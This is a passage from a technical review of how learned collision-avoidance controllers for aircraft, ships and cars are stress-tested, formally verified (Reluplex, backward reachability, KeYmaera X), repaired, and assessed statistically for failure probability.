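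Other researchers have since applied the method to cars and ships. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning and reports that this found more probable failures, and did so more efficiently. For ships, the main difficulty has been making the intruder move realistically. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that earlier work set the intruder's accelerations at fixed intervals, which could produce jerky tracks and ships that kept steering at the ownship. In their method, the learner chooses a new waypoint only when the intruder reaches the previous one, and every waypoint must bring the intruder closer to its destination.

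### Training a ship on its own failures

Müller and colleagues train the controller on the failures they find. In each round, the program draws 16 starting situations and searches each for intruder moves that make the current controller break a rule. The resulting encounters replace the oldest ones in a pool of 1,024. The controller then trains on random draws from the pool. As the controller improves, the search has to find new weaknesses.

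The specification covers the give-way duties in crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters between two motor ships. The baseline controller trained on random encounters in which the intruder strayed slightly from a straight line. The researchers tuned the training settings for the baseline over 90 runs, then used the same settings for the search-trained controllers, which makes the comparison conservative. They trained each version ten times, for 20 million steps each time.

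They tested all versions on 10,000 random encounters and on 10,000 harder ones that the searches had produced. The ranges below cover the three optimizers:

| | Baseline | Trained on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random: a give-way rule applied | 21% | 33–38% |
| Random: complied where a rule applied | 78.3% | 89–90% |
| Random: broke a rule, out of all runs | 4.3% | 3.4–3.7% |
| Random: reached the goal | 75% | 44–47% |
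| Hard: complied where a rule applied | 35.9% | 72–73% |
| Hard: broke a rule, out of all runs | 42% | 13% |

Training on failures clearly improved compliance once an encounter had developed. But on random traffic, the share of all runs with a violation fell by less than one percentage point, because the search-trained controllers got into more encounters. The gain on the hard set was much larger, but that set favors the search-trained controllers because its encounters came from their training pools. About one in 30 came from a given controller's own pool, and the rest were similar.

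However, these controllers reached their goal in fewer than half of the random runs. Müller and colleagues describe a trade-off between following the rules and reaching the goal, and show the search-trained ships making larger evasive turns. The time limit may add to the problem. The goal is typically about 10 kilometers away and a run lasts 20 minutes, so a ship must average more than 8 m/s even without a detour.

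The specification also leaves out the stand-on duty. A controller that turned away from every ship would not be penalized under these rules, although at sea it would often confuse crews that expected it to hold course. Even the best version broke the rule in about one in ten random encounters where it applied. To guarantee compliance, the researchers suggest adding a safeguard that overrides any action that would break the rules.

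### When the search finds nothing

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft searches, Lee and colleagues found no NMAC. They call these cases uncertain, because either no NMAC was reachable from the starting position or the search missed one. In their timing experiment, longer searches found more NMACs, so some encounters that looked safe after a short search could in fact end in an NMAC.

With an earlier version of their ship method, Sitorus and colleagues found near-collisions but no collisions. That could have meant the avoidance system was good or the search was weak. The researchers suspected that a single intruder didn't challenge the system enough, so the new version controls several.

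Sitorus and his co-authors also describe a convention under which a system counts as safe if a finite search finds no failure. That is too generous unless the tester has some evidence that the search would have found a failure if one existed. The tester can get such evidence by planting a known fault in the controller and checking whether the search finds it, though a success supports the search only for faults of that kind. Katz and colleagues note in their aircraft review that stress testing gives no guarantees because it doesn't cover every possible scenario. Only the exhaustive methods in the next section can give guarantees, and only under their own assumptions.

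### Encounters that nobody will meet

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020) warn in *Learning to Collide* that some cases found by worst-case searches are almost impossible in the real world, such as a car that adjusts its route and speed to ram the car under test. Their own search places a cyclist near an automated car. It gains 10 points for a collision but loses 20 if the cyclist starts within 3 meters of the car's route. Without that penalty, the search could score well by placing the cyclist directly in front of the car.

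Adaptive stress testing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the most likely failure it finds is only as realistic as the simulator's model of what people do. Many of the ACAS X failures involved rare behavior, such as a pilot maneuvering against an advisory during the response delay before obeying it. In others, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated toward another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues think these sudden maneuvers are even rarer than their model predicts, since real pilots would already have received a traffic alert, which the simulator left out.

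A failure can also be realistic without being the controller's fault. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to generate collisions for automated cars, checks whether the car could have avoided each one. It counts a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly before impact, the car had at least 5 meters of room to the side or enough room ahead to stop. By this measure, about 40 percent of the collisions were avoidable with the simulator's built-in autopilot, and 84 percent with a learned controller. The check is lenient because a car may have had room to stop at a moment when it had no reason to. A careful driver would therefore also have crashed in some of the cases counted as avoidable.

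Müller and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting the search to intruders that obey the rules, but this excludes encounters in which a give-way ship fails to give way. It is better to run separate searches with and without the restriction and label each failure by the search that found it.

### Repairing what the search finds

After finding a failure, engineers must decide whether to fix it. For ACAS X, acting earlier would prevent some of the sudden-maneuver failures but would also increase the alert rate in harmless encounters. Lee and colleagues argue that designers should weigh how likely each failure is against the extra alerts, so a sensible team will leave some failures unfixed.

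Fixing a learned controller is harder than fixing a written rule, because retraining can change its behavior in every situation. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, warn that retraining may introduce new failures. The faulty action may also come long before the collision. Once a car is traveling too fast to stop in time, it has no good action left, so training the controller to brake harder at that point won't help.

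Repeatedly finding and removing failures does not always lead to a safe controller either. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) constructs a small network for which this cycle can go on forever. According to *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024), the cycle produces a safe controller if it ends and an exhaustive verifier is used to find failures. With an ordinary search, the cycle may end while failures remain, because the search has stopped finding them.

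Kresse and colleagues avoid global changes by using a controller that divides possible situations into cells and assigns one action to each. Their program works backward from a failure until it finds a step at which a different action would have kept the system safe, then changes only the cells involved. This method repaired unsafe controllers in three small benchmark tasks, including cruise control. It doesn't carry over directly to ordinary networks such as those for ACAS Xu, where changing one weight can affect advisories in many encounters.

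Engineers therefore need to rerun the original scenarios and search for failures again after any repair. Katz and colleagues describe how ACAS X went through 15 months of alternating evaluation and adjustment, and repeating the simulations after each change took substantial resources.

The developers of ACAS X still found the searches worth running. Lee and his co-authors reported the failures to them during development, and the results became part of the certification case before the system was accepted as a standard in 2018. Each failure comes with the seeds that produced it, so engineers can replay the encounter exactly, study what went wrong, and add the encounter to the fixed set for the next version.

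## Proving behavior over whole regions of encounters

A search that finds no failure may have missed one. A verifier can determine whether a whole region of encounters contains a failure, because it analyzes the network's formulas instead of sampling its outputs. If it finishes, it returns either a proof that no input in the region breaks the property or a specific input that does. Researchers have obtained both results for the ACAS Xu networks, but they found the most serious faults only when they analyzed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft.

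### How a verifier covers every input

For any fixed pattern of active and inactive hidden units, a network computes a single linear formula. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2020) explains that each pattern that occurs corresponds to a flat-sided cell in the space of inputs. A linear program, a standard and fast calculation, can check the formula at every point in a cell at once.

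The difficulty is the number of cells. Most of the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns of active and inactive units never occur, but the number that do can still be very large. Vincent and Schwager use a rule of thumb, the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, which gives about 2.4 trillion cells for one ACAS Xu network. Verifiers therefore try to rule out many patterns at once.

A network with two hidden units is enough to show how. It has one input x, one output y, and a weighted sum for each hidden unit, b₁ and b₂:

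b₁ = x, b₂ = −x, y = max(0, b₁) + max(0, b₂)

Suppose the property is that y stays below 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1. The verifier looks for a violation. It first computes bounds: each hidden unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. That settles nothing, because the bounds ignore the fact that the two units can't both output 1. The verifier then splits the problem on the first unit:

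- If the unit is active, x is at least 0. Then b₂ is at most 0, the other unit outputs 0, and y is at most 1.
- If the unit is inactive, x is at most 0. The unit outputs 0, and again y is at most 1.

Neither case allows 1.5, so the property holds for every x in the range. Running the network at a thousand values of x would have shown no output above 1, but it would not have ruled out a higher output between two of those values.

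Splitting doubles the work each time, so *Reluplex*, the method of Katz and colleagues, postpones it. The program treats the values before and after each max(0, b) as separate variables, lets them disagree for a while, and repairs one broken condition at a time. Suppose it has to find an x between 0 and 1 that makes y at least 0.5 in the same network:

1. All values start at zero. The output is too low, so the program sets y to 0.5.
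2. Now y no longer equals the sum of the hidden outputs, so the program raises the first unit's output to 0.5.
3. That output has to equal max(0, b₁), so b₁ becomes 0.5.
4. Since b₁ = x and b₂ = −x, x becomes 0.5 and b₂ becomes −0.5.
5. The second unit's output is still 0, which is correct for a negative b₂. Every condition now holds.

The program has found x = 0.5 without splitting. If the property forbade outputs of 0.5 or more, this input would be the counterexample.

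In their experiments, Katz and colleagues let the program split on a unit only after repairing it five times. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units often tightened the bounds enough that the others needed no splitting. They also prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

The ten properties had very different results:

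| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the "clear of conflict" score stays good for a distant, much slower intruder | 45 | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2: under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Violated on 35, proved on 1 |
| 3: no "clear of conflict" for a close intruder ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved on all |
| 4: the same for a slower intruder ahead on the same heading | 42 | Proved on all |
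| 5, 6, 9 and 10: a particular advisory in a particular region | 1 each | Proved |
| 7: no strong turn when loss of vertical separation is far off | 1 | Timed out |
| 8: after "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" in a given region | 1 | Violated |

Property 7 is the only property that covers the full range of distances, angles and speeds, so it comes closest to a general statement about a network's behavior. *Reluplex* could not decide whether it held. Checking smaller regions could also be slow. Property 6 took 50 hours on a single network, while property 3 took about 8 hours for all 42 networks combined.

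The violations need interpretation. Katz and colleagues accepted the violations of property 2, which came from the networks' bias toward repeating the last advisory. The violation of property 8 was a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the engineers planned to retrain the network.

Katz and colleagues left three networks out of their proof of property 3. Vincent and Schwager checked two of them, those for 60 and 80 seconds until loss of vertical separation, and found violations in both. The violations are probably harmless, because the aircraft pass each other a minute or more before they would lose vertical separation. Still, anyone who cites the proof should name the networks it covers.

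Finding a violation can take much less time than proving that none exists. Vincent and Schwager's program explores one cell at a time and stops at the first one that contains a violation. It took a hundredth of a second on each of the two networks that violated the property. Proving the property on two others took 20 and 32 seconds, compared with 231 and 366 seconds for *Reluplex*.

A verifier can also check the inputs around a fixed scenario. Katz and colleagues took five arbitrary inputs to one network and asked whether a small change could alter the advisory. Around three of them, they proved that no change of up to 0.1 in any input value could alter it. Around the other two, a change of at most 0.05 was enough. Passing a test at either of those two points is therefore weak evidence of how the network behaves nearby.

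*Reluplex* uses floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would be too slow. It measures the accumulated rounding error and resets the calculation if the error grows too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't strictly guarantee a correct answer.

### Turning every second and still colliding

Aviation engineers normally divide a requirement for the whole aircraft into exact requirements for each component. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) argue that this doesn't work for a network, because its expected behavior usually exists only as a set of examples. Properties like those above cover parts of the behavior, but proving all ten would not prove that the aircraft stay apart.

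One of the collisions that Bak and Tran found shows why. The ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113, at the same altitude, with the intruder approaching from 63 degrees to the left. The network orders a right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range and repeats the order every second for the next 56 seconds. The ownship turns through 102 degrees, until it is flying in nearly the same direction as the intruder, which passes within about 310 feet.

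At each of those seconds, this network would pass a check that forbids "clear of conflict" for an approaching intruder. But under the same equations of motion, a weak left turn starting at the same moment would have left about 2,700 feet between the aircraft.

### Working backward from the collision

To prove that the aircraft never collide, a verifier has to account for every possible flight. Bak and Tran work backward from all the states in which the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation, and check whether any flight that begins out of range could end in one of them.

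They first divide the collision states into blocks. Only relative positions matter, so they place the intruder at a fixed point, flying east. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, this gives 4 blocks for the ownship's position, 11 for its speed, 12 for the intruder's speed and 240 for the ownship's heading. There are also five possible previous advisories and two altitude cases, one where the aircraft stay level with each other and one where they lose their vertical separation at the moment of collision. This gives a total of 1,267,200 blocks.

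For each block, the program works as follows:

1. Take the advisory that led into the block, for example "strong right", and run the motion backward by one second. For a fixed turn rate the equations are linear, so the program can compute the earlier states exactly.
2. Round those earlier states to a grid, and run the networks once for each grid point and each advisory that could have come before.
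3. Keep the states where the output is "strong right". Discard the rest, because from there the aircraft would have flown differently.
4. Repeat from the remaining states.

If no states remain, no flight can end in that block. If a remaining state lies beyond 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, the program has found a path from a normal start to a collision.

Rounding makes the number of cases finite, but it also changes the controller, since every state in a grid cell gets the advisory for one representative point. A proof therefore applies only to the rounded controller. When the program finds a collision path, Bak and Tran run the original networks from the same starting point. If the original controller avoids the collision, they halve one of the grid steps and try again. They prove that this process eventually ends in either a proof for the rounded controller or a collision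 by the original one.

The method only has to run the networks, so their size and type don't affect whether it works. Bak and Tran suggest that installing the rounding on the aircraft could help with certification, because the controller would then behave like a large lookup table and the proof would cover the system that flies. The rounding usually reduces performance slightly.

### Collisions within a minute

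Bak and Tran tried to prove that the system was safe at all speeds in its design range, but their program usually found a collision path in less than a minute. Aircraft controlled by the original networks also collided when the researchers replayed these paths. The collisions occurred even under idealized assumptions about sensors, turns and the intruder.

The most worrying case is a tail chase. The intruder approaches at 1,100 feet per second from 15 degrees off the ownship's tail, while the ownship flies at 114 feet per second. If neither aircraft turned, they would pass about 4,250 feet apart. When the intruder is about 54,500 feet away, the network commands a right turn. The ownship turns 88 degrees over 54 seconds, back into the intruder's path, and comes within 254 feet of the intruder.

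An expected-maneuver test would have caught this early. The intruder is overtaking, so under Annex 2 it has to keep clear and the ownship should hold its heading. A risk ratio would probably not reveal it, because the many collisions the system prevents outweigh the one it causes.

In another collision path, a slow intruder at 390 feet per second catches an even slower ownship after 159 seconds. Shortly before the end, the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, and its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran consider the jump in bearing, which engineers could fix, a strong candidate for the root cause.

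### Where the rounded system is safe

Most of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with a fast ownship. For ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and any intruder speed in the design range, they proved the rounded system safe. The proof used steps of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes.

The boundary is close to the edge of that range. At 964 feet per second, they found a failure in the original networks, with the two aircraft 498.5 feet apart when they lost vertical separation. This is only 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot limit, so the violation is largely technical.

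The proved range is of little practical use for most unmanned aircraft, since 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, around the speed of sound. Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe for one pair of lower speeds, with the ownship fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. That proof took about a minute, while an earlier method had needed 227 hours of processor time for a simpler version of the system at those speeds.

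The proofs also check for a collision only once a second, so they could miss one that happens between checks. Two aircraft meeting head-on, each flying at 1,200 feet per second, close by 2,400 feet between checks, while the collision circle is only 1,000 feet across. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could cover the time between checks by enlarging the sets.

Clavière and colleagues avoid it by working forward. They enclose a group of starting states in a set, compute a larger set that contains every position during the next second, and bound what the networks could output there. They then follow every advisory the bounds allow. Their model also gives the controller up to a second to compute each advisory, whereas Bak and Tran's applies it immediately. Because the sets are always too large, an overlap with the collision circle may be a false alarm. Their example is also much narrower,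 with both aircraft at the same altitude, fixed speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second, and sensors that detect the intruder at 8,000 feet.

### What 1.5 million simulations miss

Bak and Tran compared their method with ordinary random simulation under the same ideal assumptions. They drew starting states evenly from the whole design range and ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each altitude case:

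| | Same altitude | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in any simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a collision found backward | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

An average of 0.07 collisions per batch means seven collisions in all 150 million encounters with changing altitude. About 93 percent of the batches therefore had none, and a team that ran only one batch would most likely have concluded that the system was safe. These collisions are rare in the simulation because the starting state needs both the right geometry and the right time until loss of vertical separation.

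When both aircraft fly at the same altitude, any batch of simulations would almost certainly reveal a problem, but only in part of the speed range. The slowest intruder in a simulated collision flew at 928 feet per second, while the backward method found a collision with an intruder flying at 390. In the simulated collisions, the intruder averaged 998 feet per second and the ownship 133, although one sentence in the paper describes these collisions as having slow intruders and fast ownships.

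None of these counts is a collision rate for real traffic, because the starting states do not follow any traffic model.

### Highway driving and a proof without a time limit

Bak and Tran's proofs cover flights through a limited range, but researchers have proved safety for a trip of any length when one car follows another. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) studied a network that chooses among braking, holding speed and accelerating on a simulated highway. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step.

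They first proved which actions are safe, without considering the network at all. The car behind drives at speed v_e and can always brake at b or harder. The car in front drives at v_o and brakes at B at most. The controller makes a decision at least every T seconds. As long as the car doesn't stop before the next decision, choosing acceleration a is safe if

gap > v_e² / (2b) − v_o² / (2B) + (1 + a/b) · (v_e T + ½ a T²)

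The difference between the first two terms is how much further the rear car travels if both brake to a stop. The last term adds the distance lost by waiting until the next decision. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, b is 5 m/s², B is 6 m/s² and T is 1 second:

| Action | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | More than 15 m |
| Hold speed | More than 45 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | More than 80 m |

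The 80 meters for accelerating equals the minimum distance that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety gives for the same values. If the gap is large enough for the chosen action, it will still be large enough for braking at the next decision. The same argument applies at every later decision, so the proof has no time limit.

A verifier called NCubeV then checked whether the network ever chooses an action that the formula forbids. In 3.6 hours, it found 14,917 regions of inputs where the network does. Prebet and colleagues simulated one input from each region. With the simulator's usual front car, 538 runs ended in a crash, and braking would have prevented all of these crashes. With a front car that braked hard, 3,593 runs ended in a crash. In the remaining regions, the network violated the safety margin but did not crash in these simulations.

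The network had performed flawlessly in its ordinary simulations. Those simulations did little to train it for hard braking, because the front cars rarely braked hard and the ego car always had its full braking power.

The proved formula can also protect a flawed network while it drives. A monitor checks each action and replaces a forbidden one with braking, while a shield chooses the allowed action that the network rates highest. Prebet and colleagues tested both in 1,000 runs in which the car ahead braked hard, starting from states where a crash was still avoidable. The network crashed in 99.6 percent of the runs on its own and in none with either safeguard. The monitor was an ordinary Python program, without the verified translation into machine code that a real safety system could use.

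They also tried to train a better network. In the new training, cars in traffic began an emergency stop with 15 percent probability at each step, and most runs started from states where a crash was avoidable. The new network did not crash in 1,000 test runs with a hard-braking front car, but the verifier still found 11,059 bad regions. Simulating one input from each region produced 4,852 crashes with the usual front car and 8,713 with the hard-braking one.

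A few of the crashes were artifacts of the simulator's time steps. In 181 runs with the usual front car and 40 with the braking one, the car crashed even when it braked as hard as possible, which the proof rules out. These crashes disappeared with smaller time steps, but in almost all of these cases the network's own choice of action still led to a crash.

Prebet and colleagues also found a more basic mismatch. The written specification says that braking always slows the car, but in the simulator's default setup, "brake" lowers a target speed by one level. If the car is driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20, "brake" changes the target to 15 and the car speeds up. A proof based on the specification would not have applied to the controllers supplied with the simulator. The researchers changed the setup and trained their own controllers.

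### Repairing a controller until the proof succeeds

A failed proof shows where the controller goes wrong, which helps engineers repair it. After each repair, ReachECO, the cell-by-cell repair method of Kresse and colleagues, recomputes all the states the system could reach and checks whether any are unsafe. When several repairs require different actions in the same cell of the controller, a constraint solver looks for one assignment that satisfies them all.

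The proof covers unlimited time if the set of reachable states stops growing. Every state the system could reach next is then already in the set, so the system can never leave it. Because the set contains no unsafe states, the system can never reach one.

In the cruise-control task, the method repaired and certified all five controllers. When the researchers supplied the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, repair and proof took about 2 seconds and changed the action in about 8 percent of cells. Without that information, repair and proof took about 19 seconds and changed the action in about 13 percent. Retraining the same type of controller on the failures also allowed a proof, but it changed the action almost everywhere. A different retraining method, which had no information about unavoidable crashes, produced no controller that was safe in every test.

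A task in which a small car steers around two obstacles gave a result similar to the highway one. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. Changing 39 cells took 42 seconds and made the proof succeed. The simulated runs had almost never reached some of those cells. Kresse and colleagues note that the controller may have had a rare fault there, or the verifier may have raised a false alarm because its sets were too large. The repair therefore doesn't prove that the original controller was unsafe.

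The cruise-control proof assumes that the car in front never changes speed, so it is much weaker than the highway proof, which allows the front car to brake at any moment. A proof of "infinite-time safety" can therefore cover fewer real situations than a proof that holds for a limited time but allows more difficult behavior from the other vehicle or aircraft.

### What the proofs assume

| Study | Sensors | Motion | Other craft |
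|---|---|---|---|
| *Reluplex* | Not modeled | Not modeled | Not modeled |
| Bak and Tran | Perfect | Immediate turns at constant speed, checked once a second | Flies straight at constant speed |
| Clavière and colleagues | Perfect | Immediate turns at constant speed, checked at every instant | Flies straight at constant speed |
| Prebet and colleagues | Perfect | One lane, limited braking and reaction time | Any acceleration within set limits |
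| Kresse and colleagues, cruise control | Perfect | Known equations of motion | Drives at constant speed |

A proof has to limit how the intruder can move. As Bak and Tran point out, a faster aircraft that maneuvers to cause a collision can always do so, and no controller could be proven safe against it. On a single lane, a limit on braking is enough because the front car can do little else. An aircraft can turn, climb or change speed, so a useful proof would need a realistic limit on each. It would also have to account for pilots who respond slowly and sensors that report the wrong position.

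Halving all of Bak and Tran's grid steps multiplies the number of blocks by 32, because the grid has five dimensions (two position coordinates, two speeds and a heading). A second intruder would add four variables to these five. If the intruder could choose among three turn rates every second, each backward step would have up to three times as many histories to follow.

Network size is another obstacle for methods that analyze the network itself. Prebet and colleagues report that the computation needed to find all the bad regions grows exponentially with the size of the network. They deliberately made their second network small, with 32 hidden units, and the analysis still took 1.9 hours. Kresse and colleagues avoid most of this computation by using controllers whose output is constant within each cell, but they have tested the method only on systems with few variables, and they name larger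 systems as the most important challenge.

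## What passed scenarios say about the probability of failure

Proofs still cover only small networks and simple traffic, so the main evidence for most learned controllers is a record of passed tests. Anyone deciding whether to deploy one needs to know how often it will fail in service.

Zhao and colleagues express this as the probability of failure per scenario (pfs), the chance that the controller fails in one concrete scenario drawn at random from the operational profile:

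pfs = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

Here I(x) is 1 if the controller fails in scenario x and 0 if it passes, and Op(x) is the probability density of x in real operation. The tester decides what counts as a failure, such as a collision, a near miss or a wrong maneuver.

If the tester divides the scenarios into classes, the integral becomes a sum. Each class contributes its own failure rate fᵢ times its share of operation Opᵢ:

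pfs = Σ fᵢ · Opᵢ

Suppose a ship controller has the failure rates below and works in two places with different traffic:

| Encounter | Failure rate | Share in open sea | Share in a narrow channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 1% | 60% | 10% |
| Overtaking | 0.1% | 30% | 20% |
| Head-on | 5% | 10% | 70% |
| **Probability of failure per scenario** | | **1.1%** | **3.6%** |

The same controller fails three times as often in the channel. A test set with all three encounter types has 100 percent category coverage in both places, but that figure is not enough to calculate the pfs because it leaves out the failure rates and the shares of operation. Exposure-weighted coverage includes the shares but not the failure rates.

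### The bound after a run of passes

Suppose a controller passes every test. If its probability of failure is p and the tests are independent random draws from the operational profile, N passes in a row have a probability of (1 − p)ᴺ. The tester then finds the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

This is the upper bound at 95 percent confidence. For more than a few dozen tests, it is close to 3/N.

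| Passes without a failure | Upper bound on the probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 22, the number of Imazu cases | 12.7% |
| 279, the number of scripted flights for ACAS Xa | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1.5 million | 2 in a million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

Even under ideal conditions, 22 passes are compatible with a controller that fails in one encounter out of eight. The 1.5 million encounters in each of Bak and Tran's simulation batches would support a much stronger claim, but even a low bound on the failure rate doesn't rule out failures. Most of their batches for changing altitude missed all the collisions.

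A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/N, or 1.7 percent for 279 tests. The tester has to decide beforehand how many failures to allow. If a team plans a test that allows no failures, sees one, and extends the test to the length that would have been right for allowing one, a controller whose failure rate is exactly at the limit will pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5. Betschinske and colleagues explain that under the usual statistical test for cars, a failure ends the test, and the team must start a new one after modifying the system.

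The car-safety standard ISO 21448 doesn't prescribe a confidence level, but its worked example uses 67 percent. Raising that to 99 percent would make the required test drive more than four times as long.

When a large random sample contains failures, the tester can estimate the failure rate directly, but a small difference between two rates may be due to chance. In simulations by Julian and his co-authors, the compressed ACAS Xu networks had 1,451 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in 10 million encounters, and the original table had 1,472. If the networks and the table had been tested on separate random encounters, chance would typically produce a difference of about 54. The networks' 21 fewer NMACs would then be no evidence that they were safer than the table.

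### Why a chosen set does not qualify

The 12.7 percent bound would apply to the Imazu problem only if its 22 cases were a random sample of real traffic. But Imazu selected them, and developers know them in advance. In the version with the fast hydrofoil, no ship overtakes the ownship. A controller that mishandled every encounter with an overtaking ship could therefore pass all 22 cases, and its failure rate at sea would depend on how often other ships overtook it. The real rate could also be far below 12.7 percent, since many of the cases are harder than ordinary traffic.

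A controller that passes hard scenarios may still fail easier ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that inferring one from the other requires an identifiable stress factor and behavior that changes smoothly with it. A bridge meets both conditions, so one that holds a heavy truck will also hold a car, but software usually meets neither. Software failures come from particular combinations of events that nobody would have singled out as difficult, as in the ACAS Xu collision that followed a jump in the intruder's bearing. Littlewood and Strigini therefore regard stress testing as at best a debugging aid, not a way to measure dependability.

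The bound also requires independent tests. A controller that passes or fails one scenario will probably do the same in a slightly altered copy. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model this with a second unknown, the probability that a test fails when the previous one failed. If that probability is 90 percent, then in the simplest model of this kind, 279 passes in a row give a bound of about 9.4 percent instead of the 1.1 percent for independent tests. The bound is higher because failures come in long clusters that a short series of tests can easily miss.

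One ship study described earlier tested its controller on 100 slightly varied versions of each of three encounters, and the controller passed all 300. If these had been independent draws from general traffic, they would put an upper bound of 1 percent on the probability of failure. Because they were variations on only three basic situations, they are much weaker evidence about traffic in general.

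### A thousand tests, spent two ways

Testers can also use failures to find and remove faults, which doesn't require a random sample. How they divide a fixed number of tests may affect how many faults they find. Zhao et al. compare random testing, which follows the operational profile, with scenario testing, which gives each class of scenarios the same number of tests.

Suppose a tester can run 1,000 tests and has divided the scenarios into ten classes. Random testing finds a fault with probability 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰, where q is the probability that a random scenario triggers it. Scenario testing runs 100 tests in each class. If a fraction d of the scenarios in one class trigger the fault, scenario testing finds it with probability 1 − (1 − d)¹⁰⁰.

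| | Fault in a rare class | Fault in a common class |
|---|---|---|
| Class's share of operation | 0.1% | 50% |
| Part of the class in which the fault strikes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Failures in operation | 1 in 10,000 scenarios | 1 in 1,000 scenarios |
| Chance that 1,000 random tests find it | 9.5% | 63% |
| Chance that 100 tests per class find it | 99.997% | 18% |

Random testing would run only about one test in the rare class, while scenario testing runs 100. In the common class, random testing runs about 500 tests and scenario testing again runs 100. With ten classes, the two methods break even when the faulty class makes up 10 percent of operation. Scenario testing is better below that share and random testing is better above it. (The paper's closing sentence on the common case accidentally states the result the wrong way round.)

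A controller may well have both faults. It then fails in 11 of every 10,000 scenarios before testing. If engineers repair whatever the tests find, the average results are:

| | Faults found | Failures left per 10,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0.73 of 2 | 4.6 |
| Scenario testing | 1.18 of 2 | 8.2 |

Scenario testing finds more faults but leaves the controller with a higher failure rate, because it often misses the fault that causes more failures in everyday operation. The number of repaired faults is therefore a poor measure of progress.

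Old data on large IBM systems suggest that faults can differ greatly in how often they cause failures. Many faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini put their share at about a third, while Zhao and colleagues put it at over 60 percent. Removing one of these faults would hardly change the failure rate.

The comparison reverses if a failure in the rare class does more than about five times as much harm as one in the common class, because scenario testing then leaves less expected harm. A team that worries much more about hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind a truck than about scraping a bumper has good reason to use its tests on the rare case.

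The calculation assumes that each repair removes the fault and adds no new one, which is optimistic for a network that engineers have to retrain. It also assumes that scenario tests within a class are no better at finding the fault than random ones, though a good search can make them better. If a fault is spread evenly over all classes, scenario testing is better whenever its chance of triggering the fault in one test is higher than q.

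### Turning scenario results back into a rate

A tester can estimate the overall failure rate from scenario tests if they know how often each class of scenario occurs. The tests within each class must also match the real mix of situations, or the tester must correct for the difference.

If a controller passes 100 random tests in each of the three encounter types in the open-sea traffic above, the worst case is that all the remaining failures happen in crossings, which make up 60 percent of encounters. The bound for 100 passes is 3 percent, so the overall bound is 60 percent of that, or 1.8 percent. If the tester had drawn all 300 tests from the overall traffic, the bound would have been 1 percent. Testing each type equally gives a weaker overall claim because it leaves too few tests for crossings, the most common encounter.

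Importance sampling, described earlier, applies the same idea to individual scenarios. It weights each failure by the ratio of the scenario's real-traffic probability p to its test probability q:

estimated pfs = (1/N) · Σ I(xⱼ) · p(xⱼ) / q(xⱼ)

Suppose the tester uses half of 1,000 tests on the rare class from the comparison above, which makes up 0.1 percent of operation. About 50 of those tests fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so together they add 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, to the estimate. This matches the fault's true rate, and the estimate's typical error is about 14 percent. Ordinary random testing would need more than 500,000 tests to be as precise.

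The method works badly for faults the tester did not expect. Suppose the common class makes up half of real operation but receives a quarter of the tests, and an unexpected fault causes failures in only 0.2 percent of that class. There is a 61 percent chance that all 250 tests of the class miss the fault. If they do, the tester will report a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 when the true rate is 11 in 10,000. If one of the tests failed, its weight of 2 would add 20 in 10,000 to the estimate. The method is correct on average, but a single result can be far off, and the passed tests would not reveal the error.

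Katz and colleagues recommend choosing q with the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of encounters, shifts q toward those that came closest to failure, and repeats. Importance sampling can require far fewer encounters than ordinary simulation, which would need billions to estimate an NMAC probability of one in a billion. Betschinske and his co-authors found no published use of importance sampling to justify a shorter road test for cars.

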